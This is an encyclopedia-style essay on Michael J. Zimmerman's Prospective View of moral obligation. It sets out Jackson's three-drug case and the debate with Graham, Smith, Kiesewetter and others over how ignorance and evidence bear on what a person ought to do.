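# Michael J. Zimmerman's Prospective View of Moral Obligation

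## What are the objective, subjective and prospective views of obligation?

The Prospective View is a theory about how ignorance affects what people morally ought to do. Its author, Michael J. Zimmerman of the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, holds that a person's obligations depend on their evidence. They ought to choose the option that is the best bet given that evidence, even if another option would turn out better, and even if they believe another option is better. Two older views compete with it. On the Objective View, a person's obligations depend on the facts, whether or not anyone can know them. On the Subjective View, they depend on the person's own beliefs.

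Zimmerman (2006), in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, rejected both views and defended an early version of his alternative. He developed it at length in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) and returned to it in *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (2014), where an objection by the philosopher Holly Smith led him to change his mind about which evidence counts. In *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility* (2022), he addressed the related question of when ignorance excuses people from blame.

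### What the three views claim

The word "ought" has several senses. It can express what prudence or the law requires. Within morality, it can express a mere recommendation or a prima facie obligation, which counts for something but which weightier considerations may override. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch creates a prima facie obligation, but the need to help a stranger dying by the roadside may override it. Zimmerman is concerned with overall moral obligation, which is what a person morally ought to do given every moral consideration. He identifies it as what morally conscientious people have in mind when they ask themselves what they ought to do, and its opposite is wrongness. From here on, "ought" has only this sense.

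The Prospective View also relies on epistemic probability, which is the degree of belief in a claim that a person's evidence warrants, whatever that person actually believes. Before an ordinary coin toss, the epistemic probability of heads is one half, even for someone who feels certain of heads.

In the rough first versions that Zimmerman gives in 2008, the views run as follows.

- **Objective View:** a person ought to do something if and only if it is the best option that person has.
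- **Subjective View:** a person ought to do something if and only if he or she believes it to be the best option.
- **Prospective View:** a person ought to do something if and only if it is probably the best option, where "probably" expresses epistemic probability.

Zimmerman soon drops the word "probably", because an option can be the only sensible one even when the person knows for certain that it is not the best. This happens in Frank Jackson's three-drug example, on which Zimmerman rests his case against objectivism. Zimmerman therefore moves to "prospectively best", which means roughly the option that is morally most reasonable for the person to choose.

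The three views conflict in an example Zimmerman labels Case 1. Jill, a physician, must choose among three drugs to treat John's skin complaint, which is minor but not trivial. Drug A would in fact be best for him, Jill believes that B would be best, and the evidence available to her indicates that C would be best. All else being equal (John has consented, the drugs cost the same), the Objective View implies that Jill ought to give A, the Subjective View that she ought to give B, and the Prospective View that she ought to give C. Because they conflict here, the views cannot all be true, even though they agree in many ordinary cases where fact, belief and evidence all favor the same act.

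Zimmerman uses "best" in a sense meant to fit any moral theory, not only those concerned with producing good results. Any moral theory, he argues, ranks a person's options by something, and "best" just means first in that ranking. For an act-consequentialist, the best option is the one with the best consequences. For a rule-consequentialist, it is the one that conforms to the rule whose general observance would have the best consequences. A virtue theorist ranks acts by how well they display compassion, say, and avoid cruelty, while a rights theorist ranks them by how well they give people what they have a right to. The dispute arises for all of these theorists, because each must still decide whether the actual ranking matters, or the one the agent believes in, or the one the evidence supports.

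Benjamin Kiesewetter (2018) disputes the scheme's neutrality in *What kind of perspectivism?*. He points out that it turns every theory into an instruction to maximise some kind of value, whereas a Kantian will typically think that acts have their value because they are right, not the other way round. He agrees with Zimmerman that obligation depends on what the agent is in a position to know, and would restate the dispute in terms of reasons for action.

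### Moore, Prichard and Ross

Objectivism came first in the modern debate. G. E. Moore held in 1912 that we ought to do whatever has the best actual consequences, and that someone who fails to do so through bad luck acts wrongly but is not blameworthy. Objectivists still rely on this distinction between wrongness and blameworthiness. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Peter Graham describes Chen, who flips a light switch to help someone find a wallet. Contrary to all her evidence, the switch sets off a bomb that kills twenty people. An objectivist can say that Chen acted wrongly but that nobody should blame her.

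W. D. Ross defended the objective view in *The Right and the Good* (1930). If I promise to return your book by Friday, my duty is to get it to you, and "success and failure are the only test". I therefore fulfil my duty if I wrap the parcel carelessly and it arrives, but not if I wrap it carefully and it gets lost. Ross saw that this sounds odd, and tried to soften it by calling the careful sender's conduct morally better, though not right.

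Nine years later, Ross had changed sides. In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, a chapter of *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), he credits the change to "Duty and Ignorance of Fact", a 1932 lecture by H. A. Prichard. Prichard led the group of Oxford moral philosophers to which Ross belonged, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Harold Arthur Prichard*. The lecture makes two main objections to objectivism. First, if my duty is to bring about a certain result, I can never know that I have a duty, because I can never know that anything I do will have that result. Second, objectivism conflicts with what we think about precautions. We say that a driver coming out of a side road ought to slow down. On the Objective View, that is true only if there is in fact traffic on the main road, and a driver who slows down and finds it empty should conclude that there was no duty to slow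 down.

The driver example counts against objectivism, but it doesn't show that obligation depends on belief rather than evidence, since a sensible driver's beliefs match the evidence. Prichard overlooked the difference between belief and evidence because he held that there are no probabilities in nature, so that "there is probably a car coming" can only report the speaker's state of mind. If probability is only a matter of what someone thinks likely, a view based on evidence is hard to distinguish from one based on belief, and Zimmerman remarks that Ross seems to treat the two as one.

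Ross then went further than the driver example requires. He distinguished the act that suits the facts, the act that suits the agent's beliefs about the facts, and the act that the agent *thinks* suits the facts as he believes them to be. The last two may differ if the agent's moral judgment is poor, and Ross made duty depend on the third. He also followed Prichard in holding that we can be obliged only to exert ourselves towards a result, so my duty is only to try to return the book to you. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, answers that my obligation is to do what is most likely to get the book to you.

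Zimmerman finds Ross's arguments for moving from the Objective View to the Subjective View weak. Ross says that duty must be reasonable and that doing what is in fact best can be unreasonable. At most, this counts against the Objective View; it gives no reason to base duty on the agent's beliefs rather than on the evidence. Ross also says that failing in one's duty brings blame, but he overlooks excuses. Finally, he relies on the claim that one can always know whether one is doing one's duty, which only someone who already held something like the Subjective View would accept.

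Zimmerman was once an objectivist, and *The Concept of Moral Obligation* (1996) takes the Objective View for granted. In the preface to *Living with Uncertainty*, he says that Jackson's example changed his mind, and admits that he had known it for several years before he saw its force.

### One "ought" or several?

Perhaps the philosophers in this history who changed sides didn't need to, because "ought" may have more than one sense. Ross himself observed that people who seem to disagree about whether an act is right may be talking about different things, one about objective rightness and the other about subjective rightness. Many philosophers since have accepted more than one sense of "ought"; Zimmerman's list includes Bertrand Russell, Derek Parfit and Shelly Kagan. On this proposal, Jill objectively ought to give A, subjectively ought to give B and prospectively ought to give C, and these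 claims don't conflict.

Zimmerman replies by imagining that we tell Jill that each view uses "ought" in a different sense. She came for advice because she wants to avoid doing wrong, and she now has three answers about how to treat one patient. She will ask which "ought" she should act on. Ross saw the same problem, since he distinguished two kinds of rightness and then immediately asked which of the two acts we ought to do. Zimmerman adds that one can invent many more views of this kind (for instance, that one ought to do what one believes is *probably* best), and it is hard to believe that English has a separate sense of "ought" for each.

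Graham defends objectivism, but he accepts this reply. He argues that objectivists and subjectivists give competing answers to a single question, the one conscientious people ask themselves.

By 2014 Zimmerman had softened his position a little. Jonathan Spelman (2017), in *Review of "Ignorance and Moral Obligation"*, notes that he now hesitantly allows that there may be several senses of moral obligation, while confining himself to the one that is of ultimate concern to the conscientious person. The concession seems small, since Jill's demand shows only that one "ought" must settle what she does, not that there are no others. But a reviewer of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks it is more significant. Conscientious people gather information and ask for advice, and the natural explanation is that they want to find out what they were obliged to do all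 along. If so, they also care about a more objective kind of obligation, and no single sense is the one that concerns them. Zimmerman could answer that they want to find out which option is best, which need not be a second kind of obligation. It is harder to say whether that is a good description of someone who says "I want to know what I must do."

### The case against the Subjective View

Zimmerman's 2007 paper lists five unwelcome consequences of the Subjective View. People who knew the view was true could not be mistaken about their obligations unless they made an error in reasoning. Conscientious inquiry into one's duty would be pointless. Believing that a vile act was best would make it right. Someone with no belief about what is best would have no obligations. And people could be obligated to do things they cannot do, since they may wrongly believe that they can do them.

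Few philosophers now defend the subjective view against these objections. Spelman does so in his dissertation, *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* (2017). He briefly answers the last objection by letting the subjectivist add a clause: one ought to do what one believes best, provided one can do it. Zimmerman needs such a clause too, because evidence can also mislead people about what they are able to do, and his fuller statements of the Prospective View contain one.

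Spelman responds to the problem of people without beliefs by saying that we can seldom avoid forming some view of our situation, and that anyone who thinks it best to form one is obliged to do so. Spelman accepts that a person with no view even about whether it is best to form one has no obligations, and does not find this especially implausible.

Vile acts are harder for the subjective view to handle. Zimmerman finds it grotesque that Hitler's believing mass murder to be best could make it permissible. Spelman starts from a milder case, a man who campaigns against vaccination because he sincerely thinks vaccines are dangerous. Spelman says that, given this belief, it would be immoral for the man not to warn other parents; if he did wrong, it was in forming the belief. Similarly, nearly everyone, presumably including Hitler, thinks it best that people form their beliefs with care, so the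 subjectivist can condemn the carelessness that led to Hitler's order. But on this view, if Hitler had been careful by his own standards and had seen no moral risk, he would have done nothing wrong in giving the order. Many readers will find that unacceptable. Zimmerman's view faces a similar difficulty, because he concedes that someone whose upbringing had badly distorted his evidence about value could be obliged to commit great evil. His view condemns such acts only when the agent's evidence counts against them.

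The remaining objections concern infallibility and the pointlessness of inquiry. According to Spelman, Zimmerman relies only on the infallibility objection in 2014. Spelman answers that we do not always know what we believe, that ordinary people do not know which theory of obligation is true, and that even a convinced subjectivist in Jill's position would ask a better-informed colleague for help, because she wants to cure John. The last reply is true, but it concedes the point, because Jill would be asking what is best for John and, if she knows her own mind, would already know her duty. Spelman also imagines a vegetarian who thinks it best on one occasion to eat the burger in front of her but still wonders whether she is right. On the Subjective View, her doubt has no bearing on what she ought to do now, which is what Zimmerman finds incredible.

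A subjectivist can defend a stronger view by giving up Ross's final step. Kiesewetter mentions versions on which obligation depends on apparent reasons, the reasons a person would have if his or her relevant beliefs were true, and he thinks them harder to rule out than the view Zimmerman attacks. Jackson's position, as Graham reports it, combines the agent's beliefs about non-moral matters with the values that outcomes really have. If only factual beliefs count, people can be wrong about their duty by misjudging what the facts call for, so moral inquiry has a point again, and thinking murder best does not make it right. The refined view still has trouble with reckless beliefs about the facts. If the campaigner has ignored excellent evidence that vaccines are safe, a refined subjectivist may have to say that he ought to go on campaigning, while Zimmerman can say that he ought to stop. That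 seems an advantage for evidence over belief, though a much narrower one than one would expect from the five objections.

### Obligation and blame

Spelman accepts that on his view an act is wrong if and only if the agent is blameworthy for it. Zimmerman separates wrongness from blameworthiness, and holds that an agent's beliefs bear on blame but not on obligation. If Jill gives John drug B, sincerely thinking it best, she does wrong because her evidence favoured C, though she may have an excuse. If she gives him C while convinced that this is wrong, she does what she ought to do but is still open to blame. Zimmerman calls blame without wrongdoing an "accuse", the counterpart of an excuse.

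Zimmerman thinks we blame people far too often for wrongs they do in ignorance. Suppose Alf does something wrong without believing it to be wrong. Zimmerman argues that Alf is to blame for it only if he is to blame for his ignorance, which requires that he had control over that ignorance. Such control is at most indirect, through something Alf did or neglected earlier, such as failing to check. If he didn't believe that was wrong either, he is to blame for it only if he is to blame for that earlier ignorance too. This regress ends only at an act that Alf believed to be wrong when he did it. Zimmerman calls this claim the origination thesis, and he thinks few ignorant acts have such a history.

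Zimmerman has held to the origination thesis, though Robichaud (2025), in *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*, a review of the 2022 book, reports that he himself calls it "pretty radical". Many philosophers reject its starting point, that direct responsibility requires awareness of what one is doing (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*). George Sher's book *Who Knew? Responsibility without Awareness* includes nine cases meant to show that an awareness requirement excuses too many people. In one of them, Joliet hears noises downstairs, panics, and shoots her own son by accident. Anyone who thinks Joliet is to blame has a reason to doubt the origination thesis, but can still accept the Prospective View, which concerns only what she ought to have done.

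## Does the three-drug case refute the objective view?

Donald Regan devised the structure of the three-drug example in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), and Frank Jackson recast it as a medical story in 1991. Choices with this structure are now called Jackson cases. In a Jackson case, the agent knows that one option is not the best, but it is clearly the sensible one because each of the others may be disastrous.

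### The case and its arithmetic

In Zimmerman's version, Jill must again treat John's skin complaint, but with different evidence. She knows that drug B would cure him partially and that without treatment he would be permanently incurable. She also knows that one of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and her evidence gives no hint which is which. In fact, A is the cure. (In Jackson's original, A is the safe drug and the gamble is between B and C. The letters here are Zimmerman's.)

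Zimmerman assigns illustrative values to the outcomes, and Smith's *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011) presents them in a table much like this one.

| Option | Possible outcomes | Expectable value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), probability 0.5 each | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure (40), certain | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), probability 0.5 each | −25 | −100 |
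| No drug | Permanently incurable (0), certain | 0 | 0 |

"Expectable value" is Zimmerman's term for the value of an act weighted by the epistemic probabilities of its outcomes and of how valuable those outcomes are. Jill has no doubts about how valuable the outcomes are, so the expectable value of giving drug A is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25. Giving A or C therefore has a lower expectable value than leaving John untreated. The exact figures matter little, because on this scale Jill would have to be more than 93 per cent sure that A was the cure before giving it had a higher expectable value than giving B.

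The figures also show why Zimmerman had to give up "probably best". The cure, whether A or C, is worth 50, and B is worth only 40, so B has zero probability of being best. A and C each have a probability of one half. If Jill chose the drug most likely to be best, she would choose A or C and have an even chance of giving the poison.

### The argument

Jackson argued against the kind of consequentialism that judges acts by their actual consequences. In Spelman's reconstruction, he argues that Jill should give the safe drug and is therefore morally obliged to give it, which this kind of consequentialism wrongly denies. The step from "should" to "morally obliged" is the weak point. If Jill later learned that A was the cure, she could also say that she should have given A. Graham, in a 2010 defence of objectivism, agrees that Jill should give the safe drug, but takes this "should" to be pragmatic,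 not moral.

Zimmerman's argument avoids this problem by starting from what a conscientious person would do.

1. If Jill is conscientious, she will give John drug B.
2. Jill knows that B is not her best option, so she knows that the Objective View calls giving it wrong.
3. A conscientious person never deliberately does what he or she believes to be overall wrong.
4. Therefore, the Objective View is false.

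The third premise is the conscientiousness constraint, which Zimmerman calls Constraint #2 in his 2014 book. It rules out only the deliberate choice of something that a conscientious person believes to be wrong. Zimmerman points out that conscientious people must sometimes act with no belief about whether what they are doing is right, and he also allows them to risk doing wrong.

Jill will believe that giving B is wrong only if she accepts the Objective View, so the argument's premises show only that no conscientious person who accepts that view can give B. To conclude that the view is false, Zimmerman must also assume that if it were true, a conscientious person could accept it and still do what conscientious people do. That seems reasonable, but it commits him to a surprising claim about actual objectivists, such as his friends who say that Jill ought to give whichever of A and C is the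 cure. He claims that they don't mean it, because in her position they would give B without hesitation, which shows that they really think any other treatment would be wrong.

Simpler cases of risk don't create the same difficulty. The Notre Dame reviewer of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* imagines a doctor whose patient has an annoying but harmless condition. Penicillin would cure it, but for all the doctor knows, it might be poison. The Objective View implies, oddly, that she ought to prescribe it. But if she accepts that view and withholds the drug, she will think "I don't know what I ought to do", so she isn't choosing something she believes is wrong.

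Moore's distinction between wrongness and blame doesn't help the objectivist here either. It suits someone like Chen, whose evidence misled her about the light switch. As Clayton Littlejohn points out in *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty*, Jill has no such excuse. She knows that drug B is not best, so she is neither mistaken about it nor trying to do what is best. She also isn't trying to reduce her risk of doing wrong, because on the Objective View, giving B is certain to be wrong, while A or C would give her an even chance of avoiding wrongdoing.

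### Does the argument apply to every moral theory?

In 2018 the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* published Krister Bykvist, Holly Smith and Benjamin Kiesewetter's criticisms of Zimmerman's book, together with his reply, *In Defense of Prospectivism about Moral Obligation*. Kiesewetter disputes the second premise, that giving B is wrong according to the Objective View.

A Jackson case needs an option that is worse than the best but much better than the worst. Kiesewetter objects that some theories do not allow for such an option. On one Kantian view, an act is right if everyone could rationally follow its maxim, the principle on which the agent acts, and a maxim either passes this test or fails it. Similarly, for a rule-consequentialist, an act either conforms to the best rules or does not. Zimmerman had said in 2008 that all-or-nothing theories fit his scheme by default, because they rank obligatory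 acts first and all others equally last. But that ranking rules out Jackson cases. If partly curing John were exactly as wrong as killing him, Jill would have no reason to prefer B to a gamble that might turn out right.

Kiesewetter thinks that a Kantian need not consider it wrong to give B. Everyone could rationally follow the maxim of giving a patient the treatment with the best prospects. They could not rationally want doctors to pass over a safe drug whenever one of two others would cure the patient completely but nobody knows which. A Kantian could therefore accept the Objective View as Zimmerman defines it and still say that Jill ought to give B.

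Zimmerman answered in 2014 that each theory has its own Jackson cases. His example for a Kantian who stresses respect is a friend in financial trouble. You have some evidence that respect requires you to offer money and some that it requires you to leave your friend alone, and your best bet may be a compromise. He allows that on some objectivist theory the best option might never differ from the prospectively best one, but says that such a theory would also be a version of the Prospective View. Kiesewetter replies that even if respect comes in degrees, other standards do not, and that a theory can escape the argument just by being all-or-nothing.

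He is right about that, but this reply helps objectivists less than it seems to. A theory on which giving a partial cure and causing a death are equally wrong would be hard to accept, whatever one thought about ignorance. And a theory on which Jill ought to give B because of what she doesn't know already makes her obligations depend on her epistemic situation, as Kiesewetter himself says.

Kiesewetter concludes that Zimmerman should not define the dispute in terms of value. Zimmerman's Objective View says that we ought to do what is actually best in terms of what matters morally. If "what matters morally" refers to independent truths about value, the definition leaves out Kantians who do not derive rightness from value. If it refers to whatever makes acts right, almost everyone becomes an objectivist. A utilitarian who thinks we ought to maximise expected pleasure is supposed to reject the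 Objective View, but she accepts it on this second reading, because she thinks we ought to do what is actually best in terms of expected pleasure. Bykvist (2018), in *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman’s Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, also argues that Zimmerman fails to distinguish the two views clearly.

Kiesewetter would instead ask which facts can give a person reasons, and he holds that only facts available to her can. Jill doesn't know that A is the cure, so that fact gives her no reason to prescribe it, whereas the 50 per cent risk of killing John is a strong reason against both A and C. An objectivist who denies this restriction has to count the unknown fact as a reason and say that Jill ought to give A. Kiesewetter thinks Zimmerman's argument works against such an objectivist without assuming act-consequentialism. His objection therefore shows that the argument should be stated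 better, but does little to defend the view that Jill ought to give A.

### Accepting a lesser wrong

Graham is an objectivist of that sort, and he denies the conscientiousness constraint. He argues that conscientious people must balance fulfilling their obligations against avoiding the worst wrongs. Giving John drug B is a minor wrong and killing him would be a grave one, so Jill gives him B, knowing that it is wrong, to avoid an even chance of killing him.

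In his later book, Graham describes how such a person might deliberate. She uses the objective theory to assess each possible outcome of each option, applies a reasonable decision theory to these assessments, and acts on the result. He compares her to a purely self-interested person who believes that only pleasure and pain affect well-being. That belief is an objective theory of well-being, but it can still guide a choice between uncertain prospects.

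For example, suppose an act is more seriously wrong the further its value falls below that of the best available option. Whichever drug is the cure, B falls short by 10, no treatment by 50 and the poison by 150. The expected shortfall is 10 for B, 50 for no treatment and 75 for each of A and C, so Jill should choose B.

In 2014 Zimmerman replied that Graham's objectivism differs from his own view only in terminology. His reply is understandable when seriousness is measured in this way, because the option with the smallest expected shortfall always has the greatest expected value. Graham's conscientious person will therefore do exactly what Zimmerman says she is obliged to do.

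Smith developed this reply into a dilemma in *The Zimmerman-Graham Debate on Objectivism versus Prospectivism* (2018). She argues that Graham's theory either recommends different acts from Zimmerman's, in which case its recommendations are implausible, or recommends the same acts, in which case it doesn't seriously challenge Zimmerman's theory. The theories could differ if, for instance, Graham gave grave wrongs extra weight, which would make his conscientious person more cautious than Zimmerman's.

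The second half of the dilemma seems less damaging to Graham than the first. He needs to show only that an objectivist can explain why a conscientious Jill gives B, and a theory that agrees with Zimmerman about her choice does that. Graham and Zimmerman still disagree about whether she acted wrongly. Zimmerman could call this disagreement empty, since both take wrongness to be what conscientious people ultimately care about avoiding. But Graham thinks this concern can lead someone to choose a lesser wrong over the risk of a greater one, and only the constraint rules that out.

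*What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), a blog post about Graham's book, accepts much of his picture of deliberation but questions whether Jill should be weighing wrongness. We don't usually think of wrongness as a matter of degree, and it would be more natural to talk about how much better one option is than another. The post also argues that avoiding wrongdoing is a poor ultimate aim. Suppose you will soon be able to help someone a lot, a little or not at all, and you expect to wrongly help only a little. If you lost the ability to help, through no fault of your own, you would avoid doing wrong, but a conscientious person would not welcome the loss. This is also a problem for Zimmerman, who gives wrongness the same central place in a conscientious person's concerns.

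Littlejohn considers whether an objectivist could also explain why Jill gives B by treating "I ought to give B" as a statement of conditional obligation. He imagines advising a student who would do best to go to law school but will consider only philosophy. He tells her to apply to a highly ranked philosophy programme, because she ought to do that given that she won't study law. Perhaps Jill likewise ought to give B, given that she doesn't know which of the other drugs is the cure.

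The cases differ, though, in whether the best option remains available. If we take as given that the student won't study law, her best option is gone and the second best takes its place. If we take Jill's ignorance as given, she can still give drug A, which is still in fact the best option. The objectivist therefore needs a different account of conditional obligation, as Littlejohn acknowledges. He also notes that Zimmerman argued in 2008 that conditional obligation would not help.

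### Is the constraint true?

Spelman objects that Zimmerman offers no argument for the constraint. The constraint is plausible, but objectivists may find their own view more plausible and reject the constraint, which leaves the two sides at an impasse. The Notre Dame reviewer agrees that the case is not decisive. Perhaps conscientious people usually avoid known wrongs only because they can usually identify something permissible to do instead. But the reviewer also points out that it would be odd for Jill to think "I know this is wrong, but . . ." as she gives John the safe drug. The oddness is evidence for the constraint, although the thought sounds less odd if she finishes it with "anything else might kill him".

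Spelman suggests replacing the constraint with the principle that people don't deserve punishment unless they have violated a moral obligation. Suppose Jill gambles on drug A and happens to cure John. If she deserves punishment for her recklessness, the principle implies that she violated an obligation, even though she did what was in fact best. Zimmerman could not easily adopt this argument, because he thinks people can be blameworthy for acts that are not wrong.

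In his dissertation, Spelman appeals instead to how we talk about obligation. If Jill gives B and then learns that A was the cure, she may say that she should have given A, but she won't say that she violated a moral obligation. Spelman infers that she didn't violate one. But saying that you violated an obligation usually suggests that you were at fault, so an objectivist can say that Jill is reluctant to say it because she wasn't to blame, even though she acted wrongly.

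Bykvist wants to give up the constraint because of cases in which people are uncertain about morality itself. He argues that in a Jackson case of this kind, a conscientious person can rationally choose an option that is guaranteed to be wrong. In Claire Field's simple case of uncertainty about moral value, option B is worth 0, and the agent believes that A and C are each worth either 100 or −100. According to Field, philosophers widely agree that someone with an appropriate concern for moral value would choose B, but they disagree about whether B is therefore right. Zimmerman can say that it is, because expectable value takes uncertainty about value into account. This answer won't satisfy someone torn between several theories of obligation that all condemn B.

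Smith makes a similar point with numbers. Zimmerman allows conscientious people to *risk* doing wrong. Suppose Jill's evidence makes the Objective View 0.9998 likely to be true, so that if she gives B, there is a 0.9998 chance that she is doing wrong. She should still give it, because A and C are so risky for John. The same holds if the chance of wrongdoing is 0.99998, or any higher probability short of 1. But if Jill simply believes that giving B is wrong, the constraint implies that a conscientious person would not give it. Smith sees no reason to treat this belief differently from a very high probability of wrongdoing, but Zimmerman's argument requires that distinction.

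A defender of the constraint might say that believing something differs from thinking it extremely likely. Someone with a ticket in a huge lottery can be almost certain that it will lose without flatly believing that it will. But it is hard to see why this difference should affect how Jill treats John. If the small chance that giving B was right justified her in giving it, her justification would weaken as that chance shrank, and it does not. Her reason for giving B is that the other drugs might kill John, and she still has that reason when she is certain that the Objective View is true.

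This suggests that a conscientious person fully convinced of the Objective View would still give B, which would make the constraint false. Zimmerman can avoid that conclusion by insisting that nobody who gives B is really convinced, as he says of his friends, but he needs evidence for this besides the constraint itself. The three-drug case therefore forces objectivists to reject the constraint, which Smith's objection gives them a good reason to do, but it does not refute their view.

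Critics have also tried to turn Zimmerman's argument against the Prospective View. In a case of Littlejohn's, you can give your patient a safe drug worth 40 or one of two other drugs. One of these is a cure worth 80 and the other is a poison worth −200. Your old statistics professor promises to tell you which is the cure if you solve a probability problem. If you get it wrong, he will toss a mental coin to decide whether to tell you the truth. You answer "75 per cent" and he names drug A. Your answer is correct, so your evidence, properly worked out, shows that A is the cure. Yet if you are bad at mathematics, it would be reckless to rely on your answer. On these figures, A has a higher expected value than the safe drug only if you are more than about 71 per cent sure that you got the problem right.

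Littlejohn would give the safe drug, and he thinks this causes essentially the same trouble for the Prospective View as Jill's choice causes for the Objective View. But the cases are not quite parallel. If your answer had been wrong, the professor's word would have been no more reliable than a coin toss, and the safe drug would have been the best bet. You don't know whether your answer is right, so you can give the safe drug without believing that this is wrong, like the doctor who withholds penicillin. Smith's case of Harry removes this difference, because a reliable colleague tells Harry that the cautious option is not prospectively best.

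## Which evidence fixes an obligation?

Smith's case of Harry raises a question Zimmerman had left open. The Prospective View makes obligation depend on the agent's evidence, but a person can have evidence in several ways. A doctor may have read a test result, or it may be unread on her desk, or she may know two facts that imply it without having put them together. What she ought to prescribe could depend on which of these counts as having the evidence.

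In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman held that an agent's obligation depends on the evidence immediately available to the agent, which may be more than the evidence the agent actually uses. He said that evidence is available if the agent in some sense can, and in some sense ought to, use it. He admitted with "considerable chagrin" that he could not say what those senses were.

Zimmerman was clearer about evidence the agent could have gathered earlier. His 2007 paper describes a doctor driving to a patient who needs her help. One road will get her there in 30 minutes. Of two other roads, one takes 25 minutes and the other takes two hours because of roadworks, but she doesn't know which is which. Perhaps she should have found out before she set off. Even so, she ought now to take the 30-minute road, because nothing available to her shows where the roadworks are. If she was negligent, that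 was an earlier wrong and doesn't change what she ought to do at the junction.

### Harry's case

Harry is a physician whose patient, Renee, has a moderately serious tremor. He can do nothing (E) or prescribe treatment F or G. Whatever he does, the tremor may disappear or continue. Renee may also lose the use of her right foot under E, her left hand under F or her right hand under G. Smith values a cure at 10, a continuing tremor at −10 and the three losses at −20, −100 and −150. The worst possible result is therefore −30 for E, −110 for F and −160 for G. Harry can't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. But a reliable senior colleague has told him that E does not maximise expectable value, without saying whether F or G does.

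Smith thinks that a conscientious Harry would choose E, because he would not risk Renee losing the use of a hand. But Harry knows that E is not prospectively best. If he accepts the Prospective View, he therefore believes that choosing E is wrong, and the conscientiousness constraint implies that he would not choose it. So the Prospective View must be false, by the same reasoning Zimmerman used against the Objective View in the three-drug case.

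This reasoning seems to favour the Minimax View, on which people ought to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Smith calls that "a wild conclusion". If someone lacked even the information that minimax requires, the same argument would favour a less demanding view over minimax. She concludes that the argument is defective and can't establish any theory of obligation. In her view, people who lack information need, alongside the objective principles, several principles of subjective rightness, each suited to a different range of epistemic situations.

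In 2008, Zimmerman considered what people ought to do when they don't know what is prospectively best. He answered that they still ought to do what is prospectively best. He admitted that this was unhelpful, but said he had rejected the Objective View because the three-drug case showed it to be false, not because it gave too little help. Smith replies that the case tells against the Objective View only because Jill can't use that view to decide. If Jill were omniscient, there would be no reason to look for another view.

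Her example needs one adjustment. In Smith's version, Harry has no evidence about the probabilities, and his colleague relies on figures that Harry lacks. (Smith suggests that E might come out at −24 and F at 7.) But for Zimmerman, expectable value is relative to the agent's own evidence. Suppose Harry knows only that, on the colleague's figures, one of F and G is worth 7 and the other −100, and he has no idea which is which. Then each is worth −46.5 to him. That is lower than the worst that E could bring, so the Prospective View implies that he ought to choose E, and the case is no longer a counterexample. It is a counterexample only if the colleague is reporting what Harry's own evidence supports. The Notre Dame reviewer of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* presents the case this way. Harry's evidence settles the probabilities, but he hasn't worked them out and must decide now.

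Littlejohn's puzzle about the statistics professor depends on the same gap between having evidence and working out what it implies. The professor says that 40 per cent of widgets come from Alphatown, where 3 per cent are defective, and 60 per cent from Betaville, where 6 per cent are. Your evidence therefore implies a 75 per cent probability (0.036 ÷ 0.048) that a defective widget came from Betaville, even if you can't do the calculation. Littlejohn doubts that it would help to count your confidence in your arithmetic as further evidence, because overconfident people would then be obliged to take risks they should avoid.

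### The 2014 revision

In *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, Zimmerman conceded that a conscientious Harry would choose E. He kept the constraint but changed his account of evidence so that only evidence the agent has availed herself of counts. The probabilities that matter are therefore the degrees of belief that she holds and is justified in holding. Degrees of belief that her evidence would justify but that she hasn't formed don't count. If this leaves no probabilities, some principle that doesn't need them must pick out the best bet.

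Harry has no justified opinion about how likely F and G are to cost Renee a hand, so the figures implicit in his evidence have no bearing on what he ought to do. E can be his best bet, and he can choose it without believing that it is wrong. The revision also deals with the widget puzzle. If you are bad at mathematics and have little reason to trust your answer, you ought to give the safe drug even if the answer is right. Being overconfident in your answer doesn't change this, because the confidence isn't justified.

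According to Spelman's review, Zimmerman argues in his 2014 book that no theory of obligation can be supplemented with a principle of guidance more practicable than the theory itself. He therefore could not accept Smith's proposal and add a rule of thumb for people in Harry's position. His theory has to give the right result for Harry on its own.

The revision may not go far enough. Suppose Harry has formed a justified degree of belief about every outcome but hasn't multiplied these by the outcomes' values and added up the results. His colleague has done so, and tells him only that E does not come out best. Guessing between F and G still seems too dangerous. Zimmerman allows that the best bet is not always the option with the greatest expected value, so he could say that E is the best bet for someone who hasn't finished the calculation. But obligation would then depend on how far the agent's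 reasoning had got, which makes it harder to explain why obligation shouldn't depend only on what the agent believes. Spelman argues in his dissertation that the main reason for basing obligation on evidence rather than facts, that it is wrong to take unreasonable risks, is also a reason for basing it on belief rather than evidence. Zimmerman does not go that far, because he requires the beliefs to be justified, and so he can still condemn people who act on reckless ones.

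Bykvist thinks that the revised view has "very troubling substantive implications", which conflict with all the traditional moral theories and with Zimmerman's own earlier position. In one of the Notre Dame reviewer's examples, you must choose at once between two options with the same possible benefit. One could be disastrous and the other is at worst neutral, so you conclude that you must take the safe one. Then you get another moment to think, realise that the risky option is more likely to bring the benefit and very unlikely to lead to disaster, and change your mind. The revised view implies that your first judgment was correct and that your obligation changed when you formed new beliefs, though it would be natural to say that the first judgment was mistaken.

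In another of the reviewer's examples, you ask a better-informed guru which of two options to take. Your justified beliefs favour the first, but the guru knows that it would be disastrous. Whichever option he recommends, your justified beliefs will then favour it, so his answer will be true even if he perversely recommends the first. The unrevised view has the same problem, because an adviser's word also changes the evidence available to you. The problem about reflection, however, is new to the revision, because thinking about your evidence doesn't change your total evidence.

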